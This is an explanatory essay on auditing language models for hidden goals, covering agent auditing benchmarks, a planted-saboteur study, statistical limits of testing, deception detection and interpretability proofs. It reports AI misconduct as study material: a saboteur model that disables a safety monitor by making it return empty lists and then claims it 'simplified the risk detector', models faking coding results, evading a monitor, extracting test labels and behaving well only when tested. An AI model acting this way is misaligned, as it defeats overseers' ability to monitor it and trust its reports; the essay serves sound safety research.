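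A successful run may contain one right guess and nine wrong ones, so a success rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the agent's claims are right. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent knew which guess was right. An auditor of a real model would have to test all ten. The scoring can also be too harsh, because Llama has quirks of its own, and an agent that correctly reported one would get no credit.

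With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time according to the team's March 2026 summary, and 35.5% according to the paper. The three best tools, none of which examines the model's internals, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. With each tool, a helper model writes many varied inputs, the target model responds to them, and the agent reads the results. One tool gives the target model the opening words of its own answer, another has it write the user's side of the conversation, and the third gives it plain text to continue.

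The tools that do look inside had mixed results, which depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| Target models | Chat alone | Average with an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Taught by documents, weaker hiding | 40.2% | 46.9% |
| Taught by example, weaker hiding | about 34% | about 34% |
| Taught by documents, stronger hiding | baseline | 3.5 points lower |
| Taught by example, stronger hiding | baseline | 3.8 points lower |

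On the hardest group of models, those taught by example with stronger hiding, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. One internal tool, steering the model towards honesty, lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often confessed to misconduct they had not engaged in, and the agent wasted time on these false leads.

### Evidence that the agent had and didn't use

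Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent by asking a language model whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test barely helped the agent. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three explanations for it.

In two thirds of the runs that offered a plain text completion tool, the agent never used it. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their summary that agents often try a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary conversation.

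Agents also pursue uninformative leads. Some received summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing agent, had already held with the target model. These agents asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents without the summaries, and half of them used those questions to follow up on possible problems raised by Petri, such as self-preservation.

Finally, an agent can have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. For the model that hard-codes test results, the sparse autoencoder's output included a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and code but never checked whether the model was faking its solutions.

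The agents should have checked leads from internal tools by questioning the model, as one did with the model that opposes AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent identified this model in 1 of 16 runs. With the sparse autoencoder it did so in 8, because the features pointed to regulation and criticism of governments, and the agent then asked the model about AI laws until a selective bias became clear. Activation oracles, which answer questions about a model's activations, led to success in 14 runs, but two of the tools that don't look inside the model each succeeded in 15. For the model that flatters Anthropic researchers, no internal tool helped. Having the model write the user's messages solved that case in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic.

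Because of the gap, a reviewer should ask for the tool's raw output as well as the agent's conclusion. She may notice a feature that the agent ignored.

### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic's models help build their successors, so a model that secretly sabotaged this work could make the next one less safe. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the company's usual audit would detect such a model.

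Researchers trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knows about Anthropic's internal work, and used two benign models for comparison. To make the training data, they instructed a model to sabotage tasks for Anthropic, collected its answers, and removed the instructions. They did not train the saboteurs to avoid detection. An auditing agent then tested all five models, generating about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, had two hours to classify the models.

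He judged all five models correctly. He put the chance that each saboteur was trying to harm Anthropic above 97%, and the chance for each benign model below 50%. Five models is a small sample, and coin tosses would get all five right one time in 32, but his probabilities also clearly separated the two groups.

Working alone, the agent found only one of the three saboteurs, the one that the researchers had trained to do as much damage as possible. Neither its report nor its average scores separated the other two from the benign models. The agent had almost always flagged the evidence in its summaries of individual conversations, but lost it when condensing thousands of conversations into one report, because the benign models also misbehaved in various erratic ways. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent would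 have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the public version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less.

In one of these transcripts, someone asks the model to repair a service that monitors AI systems for signs of deception and self-preservation. The service is crashing because it runs out of memory. The model rewrites the functions that load the warning patterns so that they return empty lists, then reports that the service is fixed and that it has "simplified the risk detector". A programmer can see from the code that the monitor no longer detects anything, without having to trust the auditing agent. Another transcript contains the model's reasoning, which mentions its "actual hidden goal". The reasoning is easier to read but weaker as evidence, because the researchers suspect that such statements may result from their training method and would not appear in a more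 realistic saboteur.

The audit relied on behaviour, and the published account mentions no interpretability tools. Outsiders can read the transcripts but can't replay them, because the models are private versions of Claude.

### Turning a lead into something a reader can replay

In the successful audits that used internal tools, the tools mostly suggested what to look for, and a conversation then confirmed it. Reading the activations led the agent to ask about bottled water, and the features about regulation led it to ask about AI laws. Even the Sokoban study, whose claim was about the network's internals, ended with a count of which route the network took. The omelette experiment is the main exception among the language-model experiments, because it used interventions to tie particular features to the behaviour.

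Conversations are convenient evidence to require because they are easy to rerun without access to the model's activations, and readers with no training in interpretability can judge them. But one striking conversation is not enough, since models occasionally behave oddly and an agent that holds thousands of conversations will find some odd ones.

Suppose an agent reports that a model is biased against AI regulation. It should supply, say, 100 questions about AI bills, 100 matched questions about food or aviation bills, and the rule for deciding whether an answer is critical. It should also predict that the model will criticise at least 60 of the AI bills and at most 25 of the others, while an earlier version of the model will criticise at most 25 in either set. (The numbers are invented.) A checker can then write another 200 questions. If the model criticises only 30 of the new AI bills,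 the claim has failed.

If the claim passes, it establishes that the model's answers to questions about laws are biased. To claim that the model has the goal of preventing regulation, the agent must predict what the model will do in a different kind of situation, as the hidden-objective researchers did with mistakes outside the training. It might predict that the model will also leave the strongest arguments for a bill out of a summary for a legislator, or introduce errors into a tool for enforcing AI laws. If the bias shows up only in the answers, "a habit of criticising AI laws" is the better description.

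### The answer-key objection

Apart from the Sokoban studies, all these results come from models in which researchers planted the flaws, so they knew the right answers and could count the successes. Nobody has a list of a real model's hidden objectives, and there may be none. A sceptic can therefore object that a success rate on planted flaws is weak evidence of how often the same methods would find real ones.

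The researchers accept much of this. Anthropic points out that researchers know which behaviours they planted, so they can measure how much an auditor finds, but concedes that planted behaviours may not resemble those of real models. Sheshadri and colleagues point to earlier work showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model's internals, which may make planted flaws easier to find than flaws that emerge gradually. Because nobody knows which training method best resembles the problems of future models, they recommend testing every tool on models trained in several ways, and the differences between their own groups support this. Treutlein and colleagues limit their conclusion to saboteurs that don't hide. They expect that models that underperform subtly or notice they are being tested would be much harder to catch.

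*How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models deliberately given a flaw, which the field calls model organisms. It measured how readily each one stated its planted bias and how often an auditing agent without internal tools discovered the bias. The two were strongly correlated, at 0.79. A high discovery rate may therefore partly reflect how readily the planted models state their biases, and a model that had learned on its own to conceal a goal might be much less likely to reveal it.

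Some evidence comes from models without planted flaws. Anthropic reports that a second agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found behaviours in Claude 4 that the company then described in its published assessment of the model. The same agent had found 7 of 10 behaviours in tests where they were planted. Nobody can calculate such a fraction for Claude 4, because the total number of behaviours is unknown.

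The objection is much more damaging to success rates than to individual findings. Given the prompts, the model and a prediction made in advance, a person can see that a model has disabled a monitor, or count how many AI bills it criticises, without an answer key. The answer key matters for estimating what an audit has missed, and so for any claim that a goal is absent. It also matters for explaining why a model behaves as it does. The researchers could confirm that the chocolate in the omelette came from a belief about reward models because they had planted that belief. In a model with no planted belief, an agent can support such an explanation only by using it to predict behaviour that nobody has yet seen, and by ruling out rival explanations that predict the same thing.

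## Claims about goals that resist checking

People who order an audit often want a claim that no agent can put into an evidence artifact, such as "this model has no hidden goal" or "it lied on purpose". An agent can usually offer a narrower claim that a checker can test. The narrower claim is useful, but readers can easily mistake it for the one they asked about, so the agent's report has to distinguish the two.

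### "The model has no hidden goal"

The claim that nothing is wrong with a model covers every input the model might ever receive, so no transcript can prove it. A single transcript in which the model disables a safety monitor is enough to disprove it. The closest claim a checker can test is a limit on how often a particular failure occurs on a particular kind of input.

When a model passes every test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its failure rate. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, its chance of passing n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After the model passes 3,000 tests, the checker can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/3,000, or 0.1%.

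Medical researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" doesn't mean a drug is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Asking similar questions about a model shows how little the 0.1% covers.

A 0.1% limit on the failure rate still allows many failures in heavy use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the number of queries. By that estimate, a model that handles ten million requests a day could fail almost 10,000 times a day and still be within the limit. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the checker would need 30 million tests without a failure.

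The limit also applies only to the kind of input that the checker sampled. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out, for drugs, that the rule works for subgroups too. If only 150 of the 3,000 tests gave the model access to a company's servers, the limit for that situation is 3/150, or 2%. The tests provide no limit for situations they didn't cover.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) measures the mismatch between test inputs and real ones with τ, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of inputs give to any event. This mismatch can make a risk estimate wrong by up to τ times the worst possible loss. If τ is 0.02 and every failure counts as 1, an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate in testing becomes 2.1% in deployment. Nobody knows τ for a future deployment, and a deceptive model might misbehave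 only on inputs that tests don't include, such as emails dated after its release.

Finally, the graders have to notice failures when they happen. If they notice only half, 3,000 tests with no observed failures put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.2%. If the model's sabotage is too subtle for them to notice, the tests set no limit.

### Failures that nobody has thought of

A checker can't know in advance what a hidden goal would make the model do. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem by setting a limit on the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure the testers haven't seen.

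In their procedure, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that this chance is below a threshold, say 0.1%. In the simplest version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies her money by 1.001, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.001. If she reaches $20, the testers can stop with 95% confidence that the chance is below the threshold. With no new failures, that takes about 3,000 sessions, the same as under the rule of three.

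The rule of three holds only if the testers fix the number of tests beforehand, but the gambler can count her money after every session and stop whenever she has enough. One new failure nearly ruins a gambler who bets this boldly, so the actual procedure averages over many gamblers who bet different amounts and start at different times. As a result, it needs more clean sessions than the simple version.

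Li and colleagues tested the method on about 5,000 real sessions of coding agents, with failures that an AI judge had helped sort into 538 types. Testers with perfect labels needed 3,045 sessions on average to bring the upper limit on the chance of a new type of failure below 10%. Another version needed 896 correct labels, with an AI judge labelling the rest, but took 8,943 sessions.

The guarantee requires testers to sample from the inputs the model will receive in use, or from inputs that differ from those in a known and bounded way. It also requires every true failure to have some chance of being labelled correctly. A model that hides a goal could break both conditions by behaving differently during tests and by failing in ways that no reviewer recognises.

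Instead of sampling inputs at random, a checker can also have people and AI systems search for the worst ones. Potts, a researcher at Stanford, writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) that he would rely on this kind of testing if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk in the near term. Such a search is more likely than random testing to find a rare failure. But if it finds nothing, the checker can't infer a failure rate from that, because nobody knows what share of the possible inputs the search covered.

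To conclude that a behaviour never occurs, rather than that it is rare on the tested inputs, the checker would have to know what the model computes on inputs nobody has tried. That would require a complete account of its internals. A nearly complete account is not enough, because the part of a network that responds to a rare trigger may do nothing on ordinary text. An explanation could reproduce 99.9% of the model's ordinary behaviour and leave out the trigger without lowering its score.

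Current methods are far from giving a nearly complete account of a model, since a typical circuit leaves part of even a single behaviour unexplained. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, that even the engineers who design a model often can't follow its thinking except by reading its chain of thought, the text it writes while it reasons. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

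Potts is optimistic about interpretability in the long run, but in August 2025 he could not name a case in which it had been decisive for safety. When GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively, people noticed, and OpenAI changed the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals played a part. Anthropic's later work on Claude's unexpected Russian answers was a success, but it explained a fault that people had already noticed, so it gave no evidence about undetected faults.

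### Plans longer than any test

An interpretability agent can't give human checkers a full test of the claim that a model is waiting for companies to depend on it before it pursues its own ends. Such a test would have to last as long as the plan and take place in a world where companies already depend on the model.

An optimistic 2025 argument about automating interpretability research helps explain why some questions are much harder than others. It holds that AI systems could do this research well on questions whose answers are hard to predict but easy to verify. One such question is how well a model would do on a task with the best available prompt. Another is which of several training examples would improve the model most. Researchers can answer either question by brute force, then use the result to grade any number of attempted answers.

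One AI system would develop an interpretability method on some of these questions, and a second would try it on questions the first had never seen. The method would earn credit only if it made the second system more accurate or saved it computing time, so the method would have to capture something general about the target model. An AI judge couldn't do the marking, because a system that optimised against the judge for long enough would learn the judge's biases. The agents that extracted test labels from a scoring server show that this worry is realistic.

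This approach doesn't extend to questions such as whether a model seeks power or would accept correction. Researchers would first have to turn those concepts into something they can measure, and they have no easy way to check that the measure is right.

The difference is clearest in two questions about concealment. The easier one is whether a model that does badly on a test underperformed deliberately or made mistakes. A method that predicts a model's best performance well has probably identified internal structures that reflect what the model can do, and an auditor needs much the same structures to tell deliberate failure from error. She can also check part of the answer easily, since a model that solves the problems with a different prompt must have had the ability.

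It is harder to determine whether a model is scheming towards a long-term goal. If the plan spans ten times as much text as any input the interpretability method's developers used, there is little reason to expect the method to detect the structures that encode the plan. Nobody can check the answer by simulating the future, either.

All of this is a forecast. The argument assumes AI researchers about as good as those at leading laboratories, and the overlap between predicting best performance and spotting deliberate failure is an intuition that still needs to be tested by experiment.

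Some evidence already suggests that plans become harder to read as they get longer. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate a grid drawn in text. They trained decoders to read the model's next ten moves from its activations before it made the first one. The best decoder got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. No decoder got all of the first five moves right more than 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The activations therefore carry information about later moves, but anyone who relied on the decoder would usually get the route wrong.

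The nearest claim that can be tested is about how the model behaves in a small simulation of the situation. For example, an agent could report that a model ran a company's accounts for 200 simulated weeks and never kept a password it no longer needed. A checker can rerun the simulation and add weeks of her own. But the model may behave differently in the real situation, either because it recognises the simulation or because a small company offers nothing worth waiting for. It may also form a plan only when an opportunity appears, in which case its activations would not yet contain a plan to find.

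Extending the result to real companies requires predicting how an agent would behave in situations that nobody has observed. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive bounds on such predictions for agents that act on an internal model of the world. They describe these bounds as a theoretical limit for anyone who has only behavioural data, so the auditor can't get past that limit by simulating more weeks of accounts.

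### Rival goals that fit the same record

Imagine a model that orders medicines for a pharmacy. (The model and its results are invented.) An agent reports that its goal is to keep medicines in stock. The evidence fits, but it fits a rival goal equally well, which is to keep the stock figure on the pharmacy's dashboard high. In every test so far, the dashboard has been accurate, so both goals have led to the same orders. To separate them, the checker needs a situation in which the dashboard is wrong:

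| Situation | If the goal is to keep medicines in stock | If the goal is a high dashboard figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock runs low and the dashboard shows it | The model reorders | The model reorders | Reordered in 485 of 500 weeks |
| Forty boxes expire, a note tells the model so, and the dashboard still counts them | Reorders in at least 90 of 100 weeks | Reorders in at most 10 of 100 weeks | Not yet tested |

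If the model now reorders in 94 of the 100 weeks, the dashboard goal has failed as an explanation. But the model could still be trying to avoid complaints from the pharmacist, who would notice an empty shelf. Separating that goal from the original one takes another test, with a medicine whose shortage nobody would report. Somebody may then think of yet another goal. The available tests always leave a set of goals that would produce the same results, and the checker can only make that set smaller.

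The opposite result would not settle the matter either. If the model reordered in only 8 weeks, its goal might be a high figure on the dashboard. Its goal might also be to keep medicines in stock, with a mistaken belief that the pharmacist had already replaced the expired boxes.

Levine explains that this problem is general, because the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. In a simplified version of one of his examples, an agent chooses between drug X, which cures everyone with a certain condition and nobody else, and drug Y, whose success rate the agent has had to estimate. The experimenter raises the share of patients with the condition and watches for when the agent switches to X.

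Suppose a model switches from treatment Y to treatment X once X cures 30% of patients. If the model cares only about cures, it must believe that Y cures 30%. But if it also dislikes X's price as much as losing 10 cures per 100 patients, it must believe that Y cures only 20%. It makes the same choices in both cases.

Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt that uses the points at which an agent's choice switches. If an agent chooses well under a wide range of changes to its environment, an experimenter who knows its goal can infer from its choices what it believes about how the relevant parts of the environment work. If she doesn't know the goal, she can't infer both the goal and the beliefs without further assumptions.

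Looking inside the model might help separate its goals from its mistakes about its surroundings. Arghal and colleagues trained a probe to read how GPT-OSS-20B represented each square of the grid, such as a wall or the goal. The decoded map had about 70–75% of squares right. On average, 58% of the moves that departed from the best route on the real grid were consistent with the best route on the decoded map. Many apparent departures from the goal may therefore have been mistakes about the map.

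Arghal and colleagues also ran a test to distinguish between two possible goals. In some grids, the model needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal square. "Reach the goal square" and "collect the key, then reach the goal square" predict the same moves in these grids, and the model picked up the key every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Neither goal predicts this mixture. The researchers suspect that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association partly competes with the goal in its instructions.

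An agent can claim that only one goal on a stated list fits the results. Reviewers can test this claim and add their own candidates to the list. But the true goal may be one that nobody thought to list, and a list of single goals may leave out the right answer if the model has two conflicting goals.

### Whether the model meant to deceive

When a model tells a user something false, an agent can easily put the statement and the facts into an artifact. Showing that the model intended to mislead is much harder. To test a deception detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently lack such examples. By deception they mean the strategic kind, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

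Some deceptive behaviour involves no strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, with no idea what its owner will believe. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, is thinking about what the other player will believe.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is misleading people on purpose or out of learned habit. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications with rewards that favoured some nationalities, and penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording.

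Role-play causes a different confusion. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who must answer the President's questions about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, and described its own rigid posture and steady voice as a novelist would. This answer is dishonest under the benchmark's rules, but an author whose character lies isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who was most likely to write prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher or an AI engineer.

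A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to convince Gemini otherwise. They think the prompt had really changed the model's belief about its identity, in which case its answers weren't lies. With the MASK prompts, by contrast, telling the model to stop role-playing nearly always brought back its usual identity.

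Smith and colleagues examine five ways around the labelling problem and find gaps in all of them:

- A detector could look for statements that the model knows to be false and ignore intent. Researchers would still have to establish what the model believes, and decide whether fiction counts as false.
- Researchers could label a case as deceptive when the chain of thought states an intention to deceive. The label is then usually clear, but a detector that passes on such cases may only have learned to spot the wording. It may miss a model that deceives without writing down its reasons.
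- They could train a known belief into a model and watch it lie. They would then have to check that the model had really adopted the belief, which is the original problem again.
- They could study deception in realistic work, where a model's actions can contradict its words. There are also more innocent explanations for odd behaviour in such settings, and current models may not deceive strategically there at all.
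- They could hope that a detector built on simple cases also works on strategic ones. It might, but they have no strategic cases to test it on.

They don't regard the problem as hopeless and see particular promise in realistic work by agents. A good artifact would show how the model's false statements change with what the listener can find out. For example, if a coding model said all tests had passed when three had failed, an auditing agent could build 100 similar cases in which the user will see the test log anyway and 100 in which she won't. If the model misreports 40 times when she won't see the log and twice when she will, its false reports depend on something about the log. If it misreports 40 times in each set, carelessness or habit is a better explanation.

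The first pattern still doesn't prove intent, because training could have taught the model to make false statements whenever the log is missing. The checker can test for this by varying the cue, for example by removing the log but mentioning that a colleague will phone the user with the results. A model that is thinking about what the user will learn should now report honestly, while one that merely reacts to the missing log should still report falsely. Even if the model passes every such test, the artifact supports only the claim that its false statements depend on what the user can discover. A desire to deceive the user could explain that pattern, but role-play might explain it too.

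### Two meanings of "goal"

Some disagreements about a model's goal are about what the word "goal" means. It can mean a state inside the model that represents an outcome and steers the model towards it, or it can mean the best summary of what the model does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the second approach the intentional stance, in which people predict a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smith and colleagues take this view, and say that a system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it has that belief. They think an explicit representation inside the system may be enough for a belief but isn't required.

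The readings can give different answers, as in Levine's example of a thermostat wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, and the room gets colder still. As a summary of behaviour, "it wants the room at 20°C" predicted well when the thermostat controlled a heater, but it fails here. The 20°C setting is still in the device, though, and still controls when it switches on.

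The two readings call for different artifacts:

| | A goal is something inside the model | A goal is the best summary of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent hands over | The location of the representation, and a script that changes it and measures what the model then pursues | Predictions for new situations, next to those of rival summaries |
| What would refute the claim | Changing the representation leaves the model's aims as they were | A rival summary that is no more complicated predicts better |
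| Access the checker needs | The weights, or remote interventions | Ordinary use of the model |
| What could pass by mistake | A representation of someone else's goal, such as the user's | A set of habits that happens to fit the summary in every tested situation |

Arghal and colleagues could often predict GPT-OSS-20B's moves by assuming it was trying to reach the goal square, and their probes could roughly locate that square from the model's activations. But when they patched activations, the model's choices changed only if they patched all layers at once, and only at certain tokens. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes worked had no effect. These results support the behavioural claim fairly well for easy grids, but not the claim about a particular internal representation.

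The choice matters most for negative results. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may have no internal representation of "discovered attack", because each one comes out of its search through possible moves. An interpretability agent that searched such a program for the representation would correctly conclude that there is none. Smith and colleagues don't think language models work quite like this, but they use the example to show that a regular pattern of behaviour needn't have a single internal cause.

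The trained Sokoban network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied behaved as though it ranked its plans, but they found no representation of a plan's value when they probed it. So an agent could correctly report that it found no hidden goal inside a model that reliably pursues one.

There may also be no exact fact about what a model's goal is. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at work and says he left his keycard at home. His behaviour may not settle whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket, or just somewhere flat, and there may be no deeper fact that does. Similarly, "keep medicines in stock" and "prevent shortages of medicines" might both predict everything the pharmacy model will ever do, so an auditor who asks which is the real goal may be asking a question with no answer.

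An agent should therefore say which reading it means. The behavioural reading is enough for many decisions, because a model does harm through its behaviour. The internal reading is more useful when the auditor wants to know how the model would behave in situations she can't create, or wants to remove the goal.

### Do enough substitutes add up?

A developer might reply that the substitutes can be combined. If the model passes 3,000 random tests, a team that hunts for failures finds none, every rival goal on the list has failed, and the model's statements don't depend on who can check them, the developer might argue that it is safe to say the model has no hidden goal.

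If a goal is the best summary of behaviour, the developer is partly right. The claim is then that the goal predicts behaviour, so each successful prediction strengthens it, though only for situations that resemble the tests. If a goal is something inside the model, the behavioural results make some goals less likely but can't rule out one that hasn't yet had occasion to affect behaviour.

More evidence of the same type helps least. Going from 3,000 to 30,000 clean tests lowers the upper limit on the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, but provides no evidence about the kinds of inputs the tests don't cover. Different types of evidence help more if they have different weaknesses, as they often do for ordinary faults. People who hunt for failures can find a rare input that random tests miss, and a test with a faulty dashboard can expose a wrong goal that thousands of weeks of normal operation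 would not.

A model that recognised tests and behaved well during them would pass all of these checks for the same reason. It would order correctly in the simulated pharmacy, keep no passwords in the simulated company and report honestly with or without the log. Together, the substitutes therefore provide the strongest evidence when the model has no reason to hide anything, which is what the auditor wanted to establish.

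The developer can more easily support a narrower claim. Before she lets the pharmacy model order stock for a month, with a spending limit and a pharmacist who counts what is on the shelves, she needs to know how often it would order badly in that pharmacy. Its deeper goals matter much less, because the restrictions limit how far it could act on them. By restricting the model's use, she can narrow the range of real situations until her tests cover most of it. She can't do this for a general-purpose model that millions of people use in ways that nobody has listed.

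When an agent can't test the original claim, it should report the substitute claim it tested as its finding and list the original as untested, with the reason. For example, it could report "no sabotage in 3,000 coding sessions sampled from last month's use". If the report's summary shortens this to "no hidden goal", the reviewer should send the report back.

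## What must still be trusted when every check passes

Suppose an interpretability agent has met every demand so far. Its claim that removing direction v lowers refusals comes with a threshold and named rival explanations, rerunning its script gives the same figures, and the claim holds on 400 requests that the agent never saw. A reviewer now has good reason to believe the claim. But to approve a model based on this claim and several hundred like it, she must still trust five things that the checks don't cover.

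| What she takes on trust | Further artifact that would help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one people will use | A fingerprint of the weights on the machines that serve the public, with the instructions and filters added around the model | That the developer announces later changes |
| The experiment software is sound | A second version written from the claim alone, and a run on a network whose mechanism is known | Errors in libraries that both versions use |
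| The agent raised the claims that matter | A list of questions that people wrote beforehand, each marked as tested or untested | Questions that nobody thought of |
| The agent left out nothing unfavourable | A log that the surrounding software writes and the agent can't edit | Work outside the logged environment |
| Somebody combined the results properly | The calculation, with every assumption listed, so that a reviewer can change one and run it again | Assumptions missing from the list, and wrong probabilities |

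Fingerprints come closest to settling a question, because two of them either match or differ. Developers often store a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run, which changes the weights' fingerprint.

A rerun can't show that the software is sound, because it repeats the software's mistakes. For example, everyone who ran CausalGym's released code swapped the same token positions. A checker who wrote her own version from a description of the experiment would probably have got different scores and looked for the reason.

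Missing claims are harder to notice than false ones. One model in the AuditBench study faked its coding solutions, and the agents never checked for this. They made no false claim about it, so a reviewer who checked everything they submitted would have found nothing wrong. A list of questions would have exposed the gap only if someone had thought to ask whether the model fakes its results.

Logs can expose experiments that an agent ran and didn't report, but not experiments it avoided. An agent could deliberately mislead people with only true results by choosing which ones to show.

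### Replacing experiments with proofs

A mathematical proof would remove the need to trust that a result on sampled inputs holds for the rest. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried such proofs on 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and one attention head. Each model had to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and on average the models got 99.92% of inputs right.

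Each proof guarantees a lower bound on a model's accuracy. It consists of a program that calculates the bound from the model's weights and a written argument that the bound never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A reader has to follow the argument only once, then run the program on each model. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that run.

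The longest proof tries all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. It gives the model's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but a language model has far too many possible inputs for this method.

Shorter proofs rely on knowing how the model works. Gross and colleagues found that the model's attention head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much to 41 as to 40, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters. They proved that for models of this design, one only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). If the model is right on all the simplified versions of an input, it must also be right on that input.

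| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try sequences with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Assume the worst about more of the model, with careful bookkeeping | About 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same without one of the bookkeeping steps | About 2 million | 34.9% |
| Approximate crudely a part that barely affects the output | About 2 million | 0.0003% |

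Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they have to assume that whatever the interpretation doesn't explain takes its worst possible value. Suppose the model adds two quantities that both depend on y. One is 5 when y is 0 and −5 when y is 1, and the other is −5 when y is 0 and 5 when y is 1, so their sum is always 0. A proof that saves work by finding each quantity's lowest value separately has to allow for a sum of −10, which never occurs. The bookkeeping step in the table avoids this by moving the average of one quantity into the other before looking for the lowest values.

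Gross and colleagues also found that, among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the interpretation better, so a proof can be used to test an interpretation. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) does this for 100 small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. The program that calculates the guarantee takes the researchers' interpretation as input along with the weights. If the interpretation is wrong, the guarantee may be useless but will still be true, as with the witness in a certifying algorithm.

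Using their interpretation, the researchers could guarantee nearly 100% accuracy for about half the networks and 0% for the others. Calculating these guarantees took about a third of the time needed to try every input. The researchers inspected the networks with 0% guarantees and found that many didn't work as the interpretation described. An earlier published explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of 0% every time. If an agent had submitted either explanation with its guarantee, a reviewer would have had a direct measure of how much the explanation accounted for.

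### What has happened to proofs on larger models

For each new model and task, somebody had to write a proof by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to automate this using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of many layers with one shared set of features. The proof follows the gap between the real activations and the crosscoder's version of them from layer to layer:

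gap after a layer ≤ K × gap before it + new error

K is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. For example, if K is 2 and each layer adds a new error of 0.01, the gap after ten layers could be as large as 10.23, about a thousand times the error from one layer. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem within a single layer, where small errors in four matrices combined to give an upper bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error.

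The crosscoder method gave a useful guarantee for individual MLP layers of a small language model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model. The researchers reduced one source of error by training the crosscoder to let a single feature dominate each neuron, which made its reconstruction somewhat worse. Even so, they say the procedure isn't yet practical for large models.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a narrower property, a limit on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations can differ from the real ones when someone rewords the input. In their motivating example, an autoencoder's most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned the biological meaning of "culture". After a slight rewording, they concerned workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would have let the request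 through.

The available programs can't yet verify a whole language model, so the researchers had to verify one layer at a time. In GPT-2, the guaranteed limit grew so much in later layers that they doubt the features there can still be interpreted meaningfully. The gaps they found by searching for bad inputs also grew, so the method's caution doesn't fully explain the increase. Retraining an autoencoder with the proof in mind cut the limit by about 90% at one layer, but they could still guarantee for only two or three of its 20 most active features that they would survive a rewording. Part of the reason may be GPT-2 itself, which changed its prediction of the next word after 21% of the smallest rewordings.

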